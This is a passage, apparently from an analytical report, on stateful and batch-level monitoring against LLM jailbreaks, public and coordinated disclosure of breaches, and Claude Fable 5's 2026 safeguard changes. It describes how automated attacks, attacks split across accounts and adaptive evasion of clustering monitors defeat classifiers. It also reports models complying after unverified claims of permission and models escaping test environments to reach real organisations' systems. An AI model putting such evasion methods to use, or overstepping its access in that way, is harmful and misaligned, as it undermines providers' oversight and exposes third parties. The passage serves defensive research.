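| Mathematical notation | 68.7 | 97.0 |

These losses are far larger than the rise from 0.2% to 5.5% in JailbreaksOverTime, but the two aren't directly comparable. Ming and colleagues chose threats that had already got past the detector, so the table shows how badly it handled known failures, not how much it declined overall. Three of the six threats also involved subjects its training had never covered, rather than new ways of disguising a familiar request. The results don't cover longer conversations.

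Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. Self-training relies heavily on this assumption because it works only while attacks change slowly. An attacker who can see which prompts the detector blocks has a strong incentive to make larger changes to their attacks.

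## Monitoring patterns across conversations and accounts

Attackers who can tell which prompts a detector blocks can learn from each refusal, change the prompt slightly and try again, thousands of times if necessary. A detector that judges each exchange separately has no record of the earlier attempts, so it applies the same check to the thousandth prompt as to the first. It also misses harmful projects split into harmless-looking requests, such as one for a copy of a company's login page and another, a week later, for a polite email about resetting passwords.

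Batch-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges or accounts. Researchers call this kind of defence stateful because it keeps a record of earlier requests.

### Counting flags on each account

The simplest way for a provider to find patterns across conversations is to log each flag with the account, the time and the type of harm, and count the flags on each account. Software can also link accounts that share a payment method or internet address, and group requests with similar meanings regardless of who sent them. The provider sends suspicious groups and accounts with many flags to a more capable model or a human investigator. The investigator can read the conversations and then clear, restrict or suspend the accounts.

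Suppose a classifier flags 0.05% of harmless exchanges. A harmless user with 1,000 exchanges then expects 0.5 flags. If flags are independent, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of five or more:

P(5 or more) = 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2! + 0.5³/3! + 0.5⁴/4!) ≈ 0.00017

Among a million such users, about 170 would reach five flags by chance. If investigators reviewed every account with at least one flag, they would review about 393,000 innocent ones. Someone probing the classifier with prompts that it flags half the time would reach five flags after about ten attempts.

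However, flags on harmless questions are concentrated among specialists such as biologists and security staff, whose ordinary requests resemble forbidden ones. In the next example, the average flag rate is still about 0.05%, but 1% of users have a much higher rate than the rest. All the figures are illustrative.

| Harmless users | Number | Flag rate | Expected flags in 1,000 exchanges | Users with five or more flags |
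|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists and security staff | 10,000 | 1% | 10 | about 9,700 |
| Everyone else | 990,000 | 0.04% | 0.4 | about 60 |

The same rule now picks out nearly 9,800 innocent accounts instead of 170, and almost all of them belong to specialists. One long conversation about a virus may also set off the classifier repeatedly. Counting days or conversations with a flag, rather than individual flags, reduces that problem, but it doesn't help someone who works on viruses all year.

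Verified access lets a provider compare specialists with one another. If a verified biologist normally gets 10 flags, the chance of reaching 24 is about 0.00012, close to the chance of an average user reaching five. But with a review threshold of 24, a dishonest biologist, or a thief using the account, could set off the classifier 23 times before anyone looked.

Specialists without verified status risk losing their accounts. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) warns that developers enforcing their rules may suspend researchers who are testing models for safety, and that few developers have an adequate appeals process.

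### The UK institute's automated attack

In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack that had found universal jailbreaks against two leading defences. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that the attack took about 660,000 queries and about $330 against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and about 800,000 queries and about $210 against the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. The only feedback the attack needed was whether the classifier had blocked each query.

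Anthropic's classifiers had held up well against people, who can try only a limited number of prompts. Software can try far more, because each query costs a twentieth of a cent or less. The institute expects that improving the classifiers alone may not be enough, because the attack is a general search method that developers can't patch the way they would a single bad prompt.

The search is much easier to notice across many queries than in a single one. According to the abstract of *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, the attack triggers a relatively large number of flags before it succeeds, so UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring. Its testers used accounts that were exempt from bans, and UK AISI notes that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts.

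Bans could make the attack much more expensive. If the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries and the provider closed each account at its fifth flag, the attacker would need about 66,000 accounts. Even at $1 each, the accounts would cost 200 times as much as the queries.

The institute told both companies about the attack before publishing, and both developed measures against it. The institute has not released the code or some details of the method. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help, so novices could not yet use it.

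### The mixed record in image classification

Researchers had already tried stateful detection on image classifiers. An attacker can often make such a classifier mislabel a picture by changing it slightly, but finding the right change usually takes many queries with nearly identical pictures. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping a history of each account's queries and measuring the average distance between a new picture and its nearest neighbours in that history. If the distance was too small, the provider could close the account. The researchers measured the defence's strength by how many accounts an attacker would need.

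This measure is only useful if accounts are hard to create. *Blacklight* (2020) warned that a persistent attacker with several accounts could still succeed, and proposed a defence that kept a single history of all users' queries. The defence rejected any query that was too similar to an earlier one from any user, and reduced the success rate of the attacks its developers tested to 0%.

That result did not hold when Feng, Fawaz and colleagues tested Blacklight and three other stateful defences against attackers who used each rejection to learn how similar two queries could be before being blocked (*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, 2023). The best attacks' success rate rose from close to 0% to almost 100%. The earlier testers had assumed that rejections gave attackers no useful information.

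Similarity can also mislead the defender. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) points out that a series of stills from a security camera may look like an attack. So may text from thousands of students asking almost the same question about the same homework. Text also presents a second problem, because an attacker can completely reword a request without changing its meaning.

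### Projects split into harmless-looking parts

A split project may contain no similar requests at all, so a monitor has to work out what they add up to. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much help an attacker can get this way. They used 50 hard biology questions that weak models usually got wrong and safety-trained models usually refused. A weak model without safeguards divided each question into ordinary-looking parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly. With its help on the parts, the weak model answered 50.6%. (The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing would get some of them right.)

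The team then tested whether a user's history helped detect such attacks. For each user, their system kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts and gave them to a language model to judge together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, AUROC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model trained by the team on similar attacks, AUROC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the latest ones. If a system keeps only the latest prompts, an attacker can push suspicious ones out of the record by sending harmless questions. But mixing in enough harmless questions still caused many more false alarms with every classifier the team tried.

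A prompt may not look suspicious until a later one gives it a purpose. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, therefore record what each session produced without first judging whether it was harmful. Experts list the components of an attack in advance. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and instructions for hosting the page. A language model marks which components each session produced, as a list v of ones and zeros, and the system combines the lists:

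account record = v(1) OR v(2) OR … OR v(n)

If one session produces the form and another produces the email, the record contains two of the three components. The system flags the account when the record contains a set share of the components of any attack. Harmless sessions and repeated requests add nothing to the record, so they can't lower that share.

On 336 test cases, this method caught 75.0% of attacks, compared with 44.6% for a detector that judged each session separately. Its precision, the share of flags that were correct, was about 95%, close to the other detector's 96.2%. Most of the improvement probably came from combining sessions, because a detector that read only the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history caught 72.0%. The more detailed record did better than this simpler detector when attackers flooded their history with copies of one message.

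Isak and Dressman tested only two kinds of attack, phishing and making an incendiary device. The method finds only attacks that experts have already broken down into components, and the test assumed that each attacker used a single account. The record also keeps every entry, so a web developer who builds login pages and writes account emails might eventually match the phishing list. But deleting old entries would help an attacker who works slowly.

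A monitor may recognise a split project but flag it at the wrong time. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on about 6,200 mostly synthetic transcripts of AI agents at work. It defined a window from when the agent first committed to a harmful action until it carried out the overall goal. With false positives limited to 10%, most set-ups flagged 78% to 96% of the split projects, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50% of them.

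Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often at preparatory steps. An early flag may still prevent harm, but the evidence is weaker at that point because many harmless users take the same steps.

With most of the models tested, even monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of matched conversations in which the agent refused at the first harmful step. Such a flag is a mistake if it is used to block harm, since none occurred, but it is useful to an investigator reviewing the account, who would still want to know what the user had asked for.

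### Comparing requests from many accounts

An attacker can also split a project across different accounts, as happened in an espionage campaign Anthropic disclosed in 2025. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this situation. An ordinary detector first scores each request. The system then converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and adds it to the cluster of earlier requests with the most similar meaning, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough. When a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the strongest examples from the different accounts together and decides whether to block the latest request.

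Comparing a request with cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier request. The monitor added negligible delay for about 99% of traffic.

The team split cyberattacks into separate requests and hid them among harmless conversations, most of them with coding agents. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
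|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Single conversation | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Single conversation | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Clustering helped at both ratios, but the monitor caught fewer campaigns when there was more harmless traffic, and a real service would have far more. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly interrupt 14,700 of them. The clusters are therefore better for choosing cases to investigate than for blocking users automatically.

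Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that varying an attack's wording could spread it across several neighbouring clusters, so the team changed the monitor to consider related clusters together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts built up, because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt even after switching accounts.

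This suggested that clustering might also stop automated probing. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, built their own version of the monitor and tested it on 35 harmful requests. Against a detector that judged each query separately, the UK institute's attack succeeded on 77% of the requests. Adding clustering cut that to zero, and cut the success rate of an older automated attack from 80% to 9%.

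As in image classification, attackers who adapted did far better. Their attacks succeeded 97% to 100% of the time when they kept their queries from gathering in one cluster, and every time when they misled the model that judged the clusters. The adapted attacks also beat a second system that compared both the original text and model-written summaries.

Clustering also wrongly blocked 3.5% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.35% for the detector alone. Attackers could make this worse by getting the system to block clusters that included harmless users' queries, such as questions about machine learning. With only 250 queries, 0.1% of all traffic, they raised the false positive rate by another 5.2 percentage points. A provider might then have to loosen the defence or switch it off.

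These tests are stronger evidence about clustering than about batch-level monitoring as a whole. The defences had no information about accounts and could not ban anyone, while the institute's attack could use up to 250,000 queries for each harmful request. The detectors were general-purpose models given instructions, and models trained for the task might have done better. But a provider can't reliably limit an attacker's queries if the attacker can keep opening new accounts.

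### Accounts that nobody can link

When three accounts each ask for one part of a harmful program, they may belong to three strangers with ordinary uses for the parts, or to one person who will combine the answers on a private computer. The requests, accounts and times can be identical in both cases. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor with only this information must treat both cases the same way, however capable it is.

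In a test on 91 synthetic cybersecurity tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality, a monitor with exact information about what each request provided could stop every attack only by refusing 22% to 25% of the harmless requests. If such requests made up 1% of a service's harmless traffic, the overall refusal rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, but almost all the extra refusals would affect programmers and security staff.

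The team then limited refusals to 1% of the matched harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. On kinds of task new to the monitors, at least 99% of attacks succeeded with one attempt per request, and all succeeded with two.

Monitoring works better when harmless users return through accounts that the provider recognises and attackers use new ones, because the monitor can then treat new accounts more strictly. In the most favourable case, it could stop every single-attempt attack by refusing about 0.8% of the matched harmless requests. If harmless users also arrived through new accounts, it would have to refuse 17.5%. Even the favourable case assumes that attackers do not retry. In a related calculation, their success rate reached 37% with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

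Sun and colleagues conclude that providers need something beyond the requests themselves, such as reliable identity checks, payment, rate limits or a record of good behaviour. These measures make new accounts more expensive or less useful to an attacker, but they also make the service harder to use for people without a bank card or accepted identity documents, and require honest users to give up more personal information.

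Large operations do leave traces. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect training material for their own models. The accounts generated more than 16 million exchanges, an average of only about 670 each. With help from other companies, Anthropic linked the accounts through internet addresses, shared payment methods, synchronised timing and other request data.

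One resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The network also mixed in requests from unrelated customers, so a count on one account could combine the activity of several people, some of them harmless. Anthropic has since tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which give legitimate users special access and were the routes that fraudsters exploited most.

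These campaigns were visible partly because they were large. If someone split a weapons project into a dozen requests, each from a new account, monitors would have far less evidence to link the requests.

### Privacy, retention and delay

Batch-level monitoring depends on keeping records, but some business customers have contracts under which the provider does not store their prompts or answers. The provider can still check each exchange as it happens, but it can't compare the text with later requests or show it to an investigator. If the contract allows it, the provider could keep only a count of flags. A record like Magnet's would also be small, at a few bits per account. But even a short record showing that a customer has obtained two of the three parts of an attack is sensitive, and nobody could check it against the original conversation.

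Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". Linking accounts increases the surveillance because it can connect conversations that a person deliberately kept apart. Chen and colleagues recommended storing compressed versions of users' pictures, partly because keeping the originals longer than necessary creates privacy risks. Deleting records sooner reduces those risks but lets a patient attacker wait until the earlier requests are gone.

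The evidence also takes time to build up. An account that loses access at its fifth flag may already have received useful answers that set off no flag, and a human investigation adds more delay. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor that works in real time, but in a setting that refused 4.3% of harmless conversations, its slowest detections came after about 25 harmful steps.

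## Public records of attempted and successful breaches

Providers rarely share the records that batch-level monitoring depends on. As a result, a jailbreak that one company has investigated may be new to its competitors, and outsiders can't easily check a company's claims about its safeguards. Public records could help with both problems, but "public logging" can mean anything from a leaked chat history to a report that only a regulator will read.

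### Kinds of record

| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | Who can read it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records of attempts | Software, while someone uses the model | Prompts and answers, including failures | The user and usually the provider, unless someone releases or leaks them | Immediately in private, much later or never in public |
| Curated attack datasets | Researchers and competition organisers | Selected attacks, usually labelled | Often anyone | Months after the attacks |
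| Incident databases | Members of the public and editors | Summaries of harmful events, with links to news stories | Anyone | After the press reports the event |
| Vulnerability reports | The person who found the flaw, sometimes with a coordinator | How the flaw works and which products it affects | The developer first, the public sometimes | Often after weeks or months of secrecy |
| Threat reports and enforcement figures | AI developers | Chosen cases of misuse, and counts of banned accounts | Anyone | Weeks or months after the misuse |
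| Reports required by law | AI developers | Serious harm, its cause and the response | Regulators | Within days, but only to the regulator |

JailbreakBench, a curated benchmark from 2024, publishes the prompts for each attack, the model's answers and a verdict on whether each answer was a success. Other researchers can rerun the attack without reconstructing it from a paper, and can test a new defence on the same prompts. However, the original attacks targeted models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, and a stored prompt doesn't adapt to a new defence. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, plans to write its attacks as auditable code that can regenerate the test prompts. That should make a benchmark easier to keep current, although working attack code would also be more useful to an attacker than a list of old prompts.

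Public competitions produce far more attempts. HackAPrompt, a 2023 contest covered in Schneier's *Entries Tagged "AI"*, collected more than 600,000 hostile prompts against three models, and the organisers published a classification of the methods. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou and colleagues, describes a 2025 competition on AI agents that drew 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 60,000, or about 3%, succeeded. One reason to keep records of failed attempts is that the success rate can't be calculated without them.

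The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group reports of the same event into one entry. The database is useful for finding out what has gone wrong, but news stories seldom include the prompts used, and a jailbreak that causes no visible harm may never get an entry.

Developers can describe misuse in more detail because they have the conversations. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the espionage campaign mentioned earlier. It published its account two months later, including how the attackers had misled the model about their purpose. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. These reports cover only cases that the companies noticed and chose to publish, so they can't show how much misuse went undetected.

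Enforcement figures cover more cases but provide less explanation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), Anthropic had published one comprehensive misuse report by July 2025, along with some statistics on banned accounts. A rise in bans could mean more misuse, better detection, stricter rules or more mistakes. Readers can't rule out mistakes unless the company publishes how many bans it reversed on appeal.

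### Logs that attackers left behind

In August 2026, researchers at Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs from people using AI for crime or for finding software flaws. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor keep these logs on the user's own computer, so no provider had selected the records. Talos collected many logs that the hackers had exposed online by accident, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026).

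Talos found that the attackers usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Talos saw no sophisticated attempts to disguise the requests.

One model objected to a bulk-mail operator's plan to send "account update" messages to people who had never signed up, calling it "phishing-adjacent". It dropped the objection when the operator claimed, without proof, that the addresses belonged to former users of the site. In another case, a model wrote basic tools for flooding websites with traffic before it began to resist the person building them. That person already seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions.

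These logs are good evidence that weak excuses worked for real criminals, which red-teaming can't establish. They can't provide an attack success rate, because Talos saw only people careless enough to expose their files, and quickly banned accounts would leave short logs or none. Most of the work was also programming with legitimate uses, which AI developers block less than work on biological weapons. For one credential-theft operation, Talos recovered the attacker's instruction files and tools but no conversation. In the bulk-mail case, the logs contain political marketing messages that the model wrote, but no confirmation that anyone sent them.

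### Telling the developer first

Someone who finds a jailbreak can publish it, sell it, keep quiet or tell the developer. For software flaws, the usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately, gives the developer a limited time to fix it, and then publishes. If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988 and normally publishes 45 days after the first report.

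Bug bounties pay researchers for reports, often with conditions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms bar researchers from disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed, unless it gives express consent. It is also unclear whether participants may warn another company that has the same weakness.

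Both authors have a stake in the matter. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has personally reported jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google's reason is that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Experiments by Peng and colleagues support this claim for attacks that resemble the reported one, but not for a fundamental weakness. The companies may also exclude jailbreaks for fear of lawsuits, since a written record of a known risk could help someone prove negligence.

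Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 is much more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. This suggests that strict secrecy is partly a choice, although publishing a working method for getting weapons instructions is more dangerous than publishing most software flaws.

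Longpre and colleagues proposed a more general system in 2025, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They wanted a standard form for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. Developers would accept reports of a broad range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who follow the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to everyone affected, because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models and on products built from them.

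In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports into CERT/CC's process, but developers don't have to respond. *Abuse risks are often inherent to product features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2026) examines the policies of 264 AI vendors. Its title comes from one argument for leaving such reports out of scope, that if misuse is inherent in a feature, there is no separate bug to fix.

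### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

The Inception jailbreak shows how little outsiders may learn from a closed report. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) began notifying developers on 6 March 2025 and published a notice 50 days later. The notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and credits the researcher Dave Kuszmar with the discovery.

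CERT/CC wrote that various vendors, which it did not name, had changed their services to prevent the jailbreak. When it last revised the notice, on 29 April 2025, only DeepSeek's entry included a statement. DeepSeek called the finding a traditional jailbreak, not a flaw in the system's architecture. CERT/CC listed the status of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and X as unknown.

According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news report of 5 December, Kuszmar and colleagues at CERT/CC described seven jailbreaks in July, two of which worked on Claude. Anthropic had marked both as resolved. Kuszmar tried the Inception jailbreak again a few days before the company's stock-market launch, and says that exactly the same prompts still worked and that Anthropic did not answer his emails. He described the wider research in IEEE Spectrum. AInauten's summary of that article, *How I Turned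 AI to the Dark Side*, reports that he wants companies to slow deployment and be more transparent.

The claim rests on Kuszmar's own test. If the claim is right, Anthropic may never have fixed the jailbreak, or may have fixed it in one model and lost the fix in a later one. Anthropic may also have closed the report because it judged the answers of little use to a criminal. The seven jailbreaks produced material ranging from petrol-bomb recipes, which are easy to find, to advice on enriching uranium. A public entry with the model version, the date of the last test and the reason for closing the report would distinguish between these explanations. Retesting reported jailbreaks on every new release, as Sangfor does with earlier threats, would catch a lost fix.

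Public accusations can also be wrong. Kovacs, a journalist at SecurityWeek, reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's published examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them. The company said the rest contained only general information from public sources. An independent coordinator that reproduced each finding would help both sides in such a dispute.

### Reports required by law

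Legal reporting duties mostly concern serious harm, so they cover few jailbreaks. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They also include some cases in which model parameters are stolen or a model escapes control or deceives its developer. A jailbreak would not normally have to be reported if the user got forbidden instructions but did nothing with them.

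The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. The summary may show a trend, but it won't include an example that another company could train on.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, companies submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's role, the harm and the root cause. Companies that sign the code must also monitor the press, research papers and incident databases for incidents they missed, and give users and other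 outsiders a way to report incidents.

The AI Act requires regulators to protect confidential information in these reports, so the public has no general right to read them. A regulator could still notice that several companies had reported the same method, but its ability to warn other companies in enough detail to help would depend on how it applies the confidentiality rules.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has arranged an agreement to share information privately among members that include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for timely warnings to the people who can act on them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much members use the agreement. Smaller developers and the operators of open-weight models gain nothing from it unless a member passes the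 information on.

### Measuring severity

A coordinator that receives hundreds of reports needs to know which to handle first. Software security has a common scale for this, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Jailbreaks have several competing scales, which can rank the same finding differently.

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale assigns a score for each of the four criteria described earlier and converts the total into a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may raise the result, for example when no fix is likely soon, but may not lower it.

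The scale compares a jailbreak with the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

The score also depends on how easily attackers can obtain the technique. One that is already public gets full marks on this criterion, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. This is a reasonable way to decide how urgent a fix is, but it lets a company that grades its own reports make a weakness look less severe by keeping it secret. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers publish their marking criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals.

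CERT/CC rated the Inception jailbreak as low severity on its own but stressed that nearly the same wording worked on many services. On Anthropic's scale, that breadth would not affect the rating if the technique gave attackers no new capability. Anthropic's scale suits a developer deciding whether to retrain a classifier right away, but for a researcher studying whether the whole industry shares a weakness, breadth may matter more than the harm in one answer.

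0DIN, a bug bounty programme that Mozilla started, has another scoring system, the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework. It also turns some of the jailbreaks it buys into tests for garak and PyRIT, free tools from Nvidia and Microsoft that check models for known weaknesses. A small company can therefore check its own system against attacks that worked elsewhere without collecting them itself.

### Whether to publish

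On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The announcement led Anthropic to search the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, describes three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. These were failures during testing, not jailbreaks by users. Anthropic learned what to look for from OpenAI's public account and didn't need the exact commands to find its own cases.

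Full publication lets other developers retrain on the examples immediately and lets outsiders check both the claim and the fix. But it also gives attackers the same material, and raw logs can expose people who had no part in the attack. For example, the files Talos recovered included source code stolen from victims. Open submission also attracts false and duplicate reports, and Piet and colleagues had to correct many labels on jailbreaks from public forums before they could use them.

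Publishing only a summary of a breach keeps the details private but makes the findings harder to verify. *Jailbroken* omitted the prompts for its strongest attacks, after its authors had told OpenAI and Anthropic about the results. FAR.AI went further in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which ranks four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak them reliably. A customer can use the ranking to choose a model but can't train a detector on it.

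Delayed publication tries to get a fix before attackers see the details. Whether it works better than the alternatives depends on two quantities:

uses before a fix = uses per week × weeks until the fix

Suppose 10 people a week use a jailbreak while it is secret and 1,000 a week use it once the prompt is public. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Policy | Weeks until the fix | Uses before the fix |
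|---|---|---|
| Publish immediately | 1 | 1,000 |
| Never publish | 20 | 200 |
| Publish after 6 weeks, with the fix ready | 6 | 60 |
| Publish after 6 weeks, with the fix 2 weeks late | 8 | 2,060 |

A deadline works very well here if the developer meets it and very badly otherwise. If publication only doubled the number of users, publishing immediately would be the best policy, with 20 uses.

None of the jailbreak research described above measures how publication affects later attack success. Futurism reports that researchers found one technique still working on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery. This shows that old attacks can persist, but not how publication affected their success. A provider could study this by counting attempts to use a jailbreak before and after publication, and comparing them with attempts to use similar jailbreaks that stayed private.

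Researchers have measured both quantities for ordinary software. Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosure made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. *Before We Knew It*, a 2012 paper by Bilge and Dumitraş, studied flaws that attackers had exploited before they were disclosed, and found that attacks increased by up to 100,000 times afterward. If jailbreaks behaved similarly, the extra attacks would far outweigh the faster fix, and immediate publication would usually be a mistake.

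Jailbreaks may behave differently from software vulnerabilities. Software users often take months to install a patch, whereas an AI provider can update a classifier for all its users at once. But a patch usually closes the specific flaw, while a retrained detector may still miss a variant built from the published prompt. Nobody can recall downloaded copies of an open-weight model. For the most dangerous jailbreaks, these differences favour sending the full prompts privately to every affected developer and publishing the general method, the affected versions and the result of a retest after a fixed period.

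## How Claude Fable 5's safeguards were updated in June and July 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a report of a technique for bypassing its safeguards led the US government to restrict the model, and Anthropic switched it off for all users. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a retrained classifier that blocked the technique but also interrupted ordinary programming more often.

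| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Anthropic replaces a hidden safeguard with a visible one |
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls, and Anthropic describes its new classifier |
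| 1 July | Fable 5 becomes available again |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 |

### What the launch safeguards blocked

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity safeguards, and at launch it was available only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for organisations that defend important software.

Anthropic's launch post lists three subjects on which classifiers handed requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In biology and chemistry, they diverted most requests, because Anthropic no longer trusted a narrow filter for bioweapons to be enough. In cybersecurity, they covered attacks and much work that could help either attackers or defenders. The third was distillation, the collection of a model's answers to train a competing one. Fewer than 5% of sessions included a diversion. That figure counts both correct and mistaken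 diversions, and it isn't comparable with the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic reported for Sonnet 4.5, because one session can contain many exchanges.

Anthropic also began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, to look for attacks spread over many requests.

A fourth safeguard limited help with developing advanced language models, and at first users couldn't see when it was active. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". The company apologised and replaced the hidden limit with the same visible switch to Opus 4.8. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), it explained that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden one could be narrower,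 so making the safeguard visible meant more false positives, at least in the short term.

Anthropic had not expected the safeguards to be unbreakable. It predicted in its system card that the cybersecurity classifiers would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could back up and retry after each block, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with that model's default safeguards. In a public bug bounty on a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, about 100,000 attempts produced two narrow jailbreaks and no universal one. However, participants couldn't automate their attacks through direct access to the model or rewind a conversation after a block.

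The UK's AI Security Institute got further, developing a jailbreak within a few hours that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. Anthropic reported these results in the system card on launch day.

### Claims made in launch week

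The first public claims of a jailbreak came within hours of the release. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that eleven techniques already in the bug bounty programme's catalogue worked in that time. 0DIN sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in such findings. One of Anthropic's outside testers had tried 30 public jailbreaks on harmful cybersecurity requests and got no harmful answers. Both results could be right if 0DIN tested subjects other than cybersecurity or used longer conversations.

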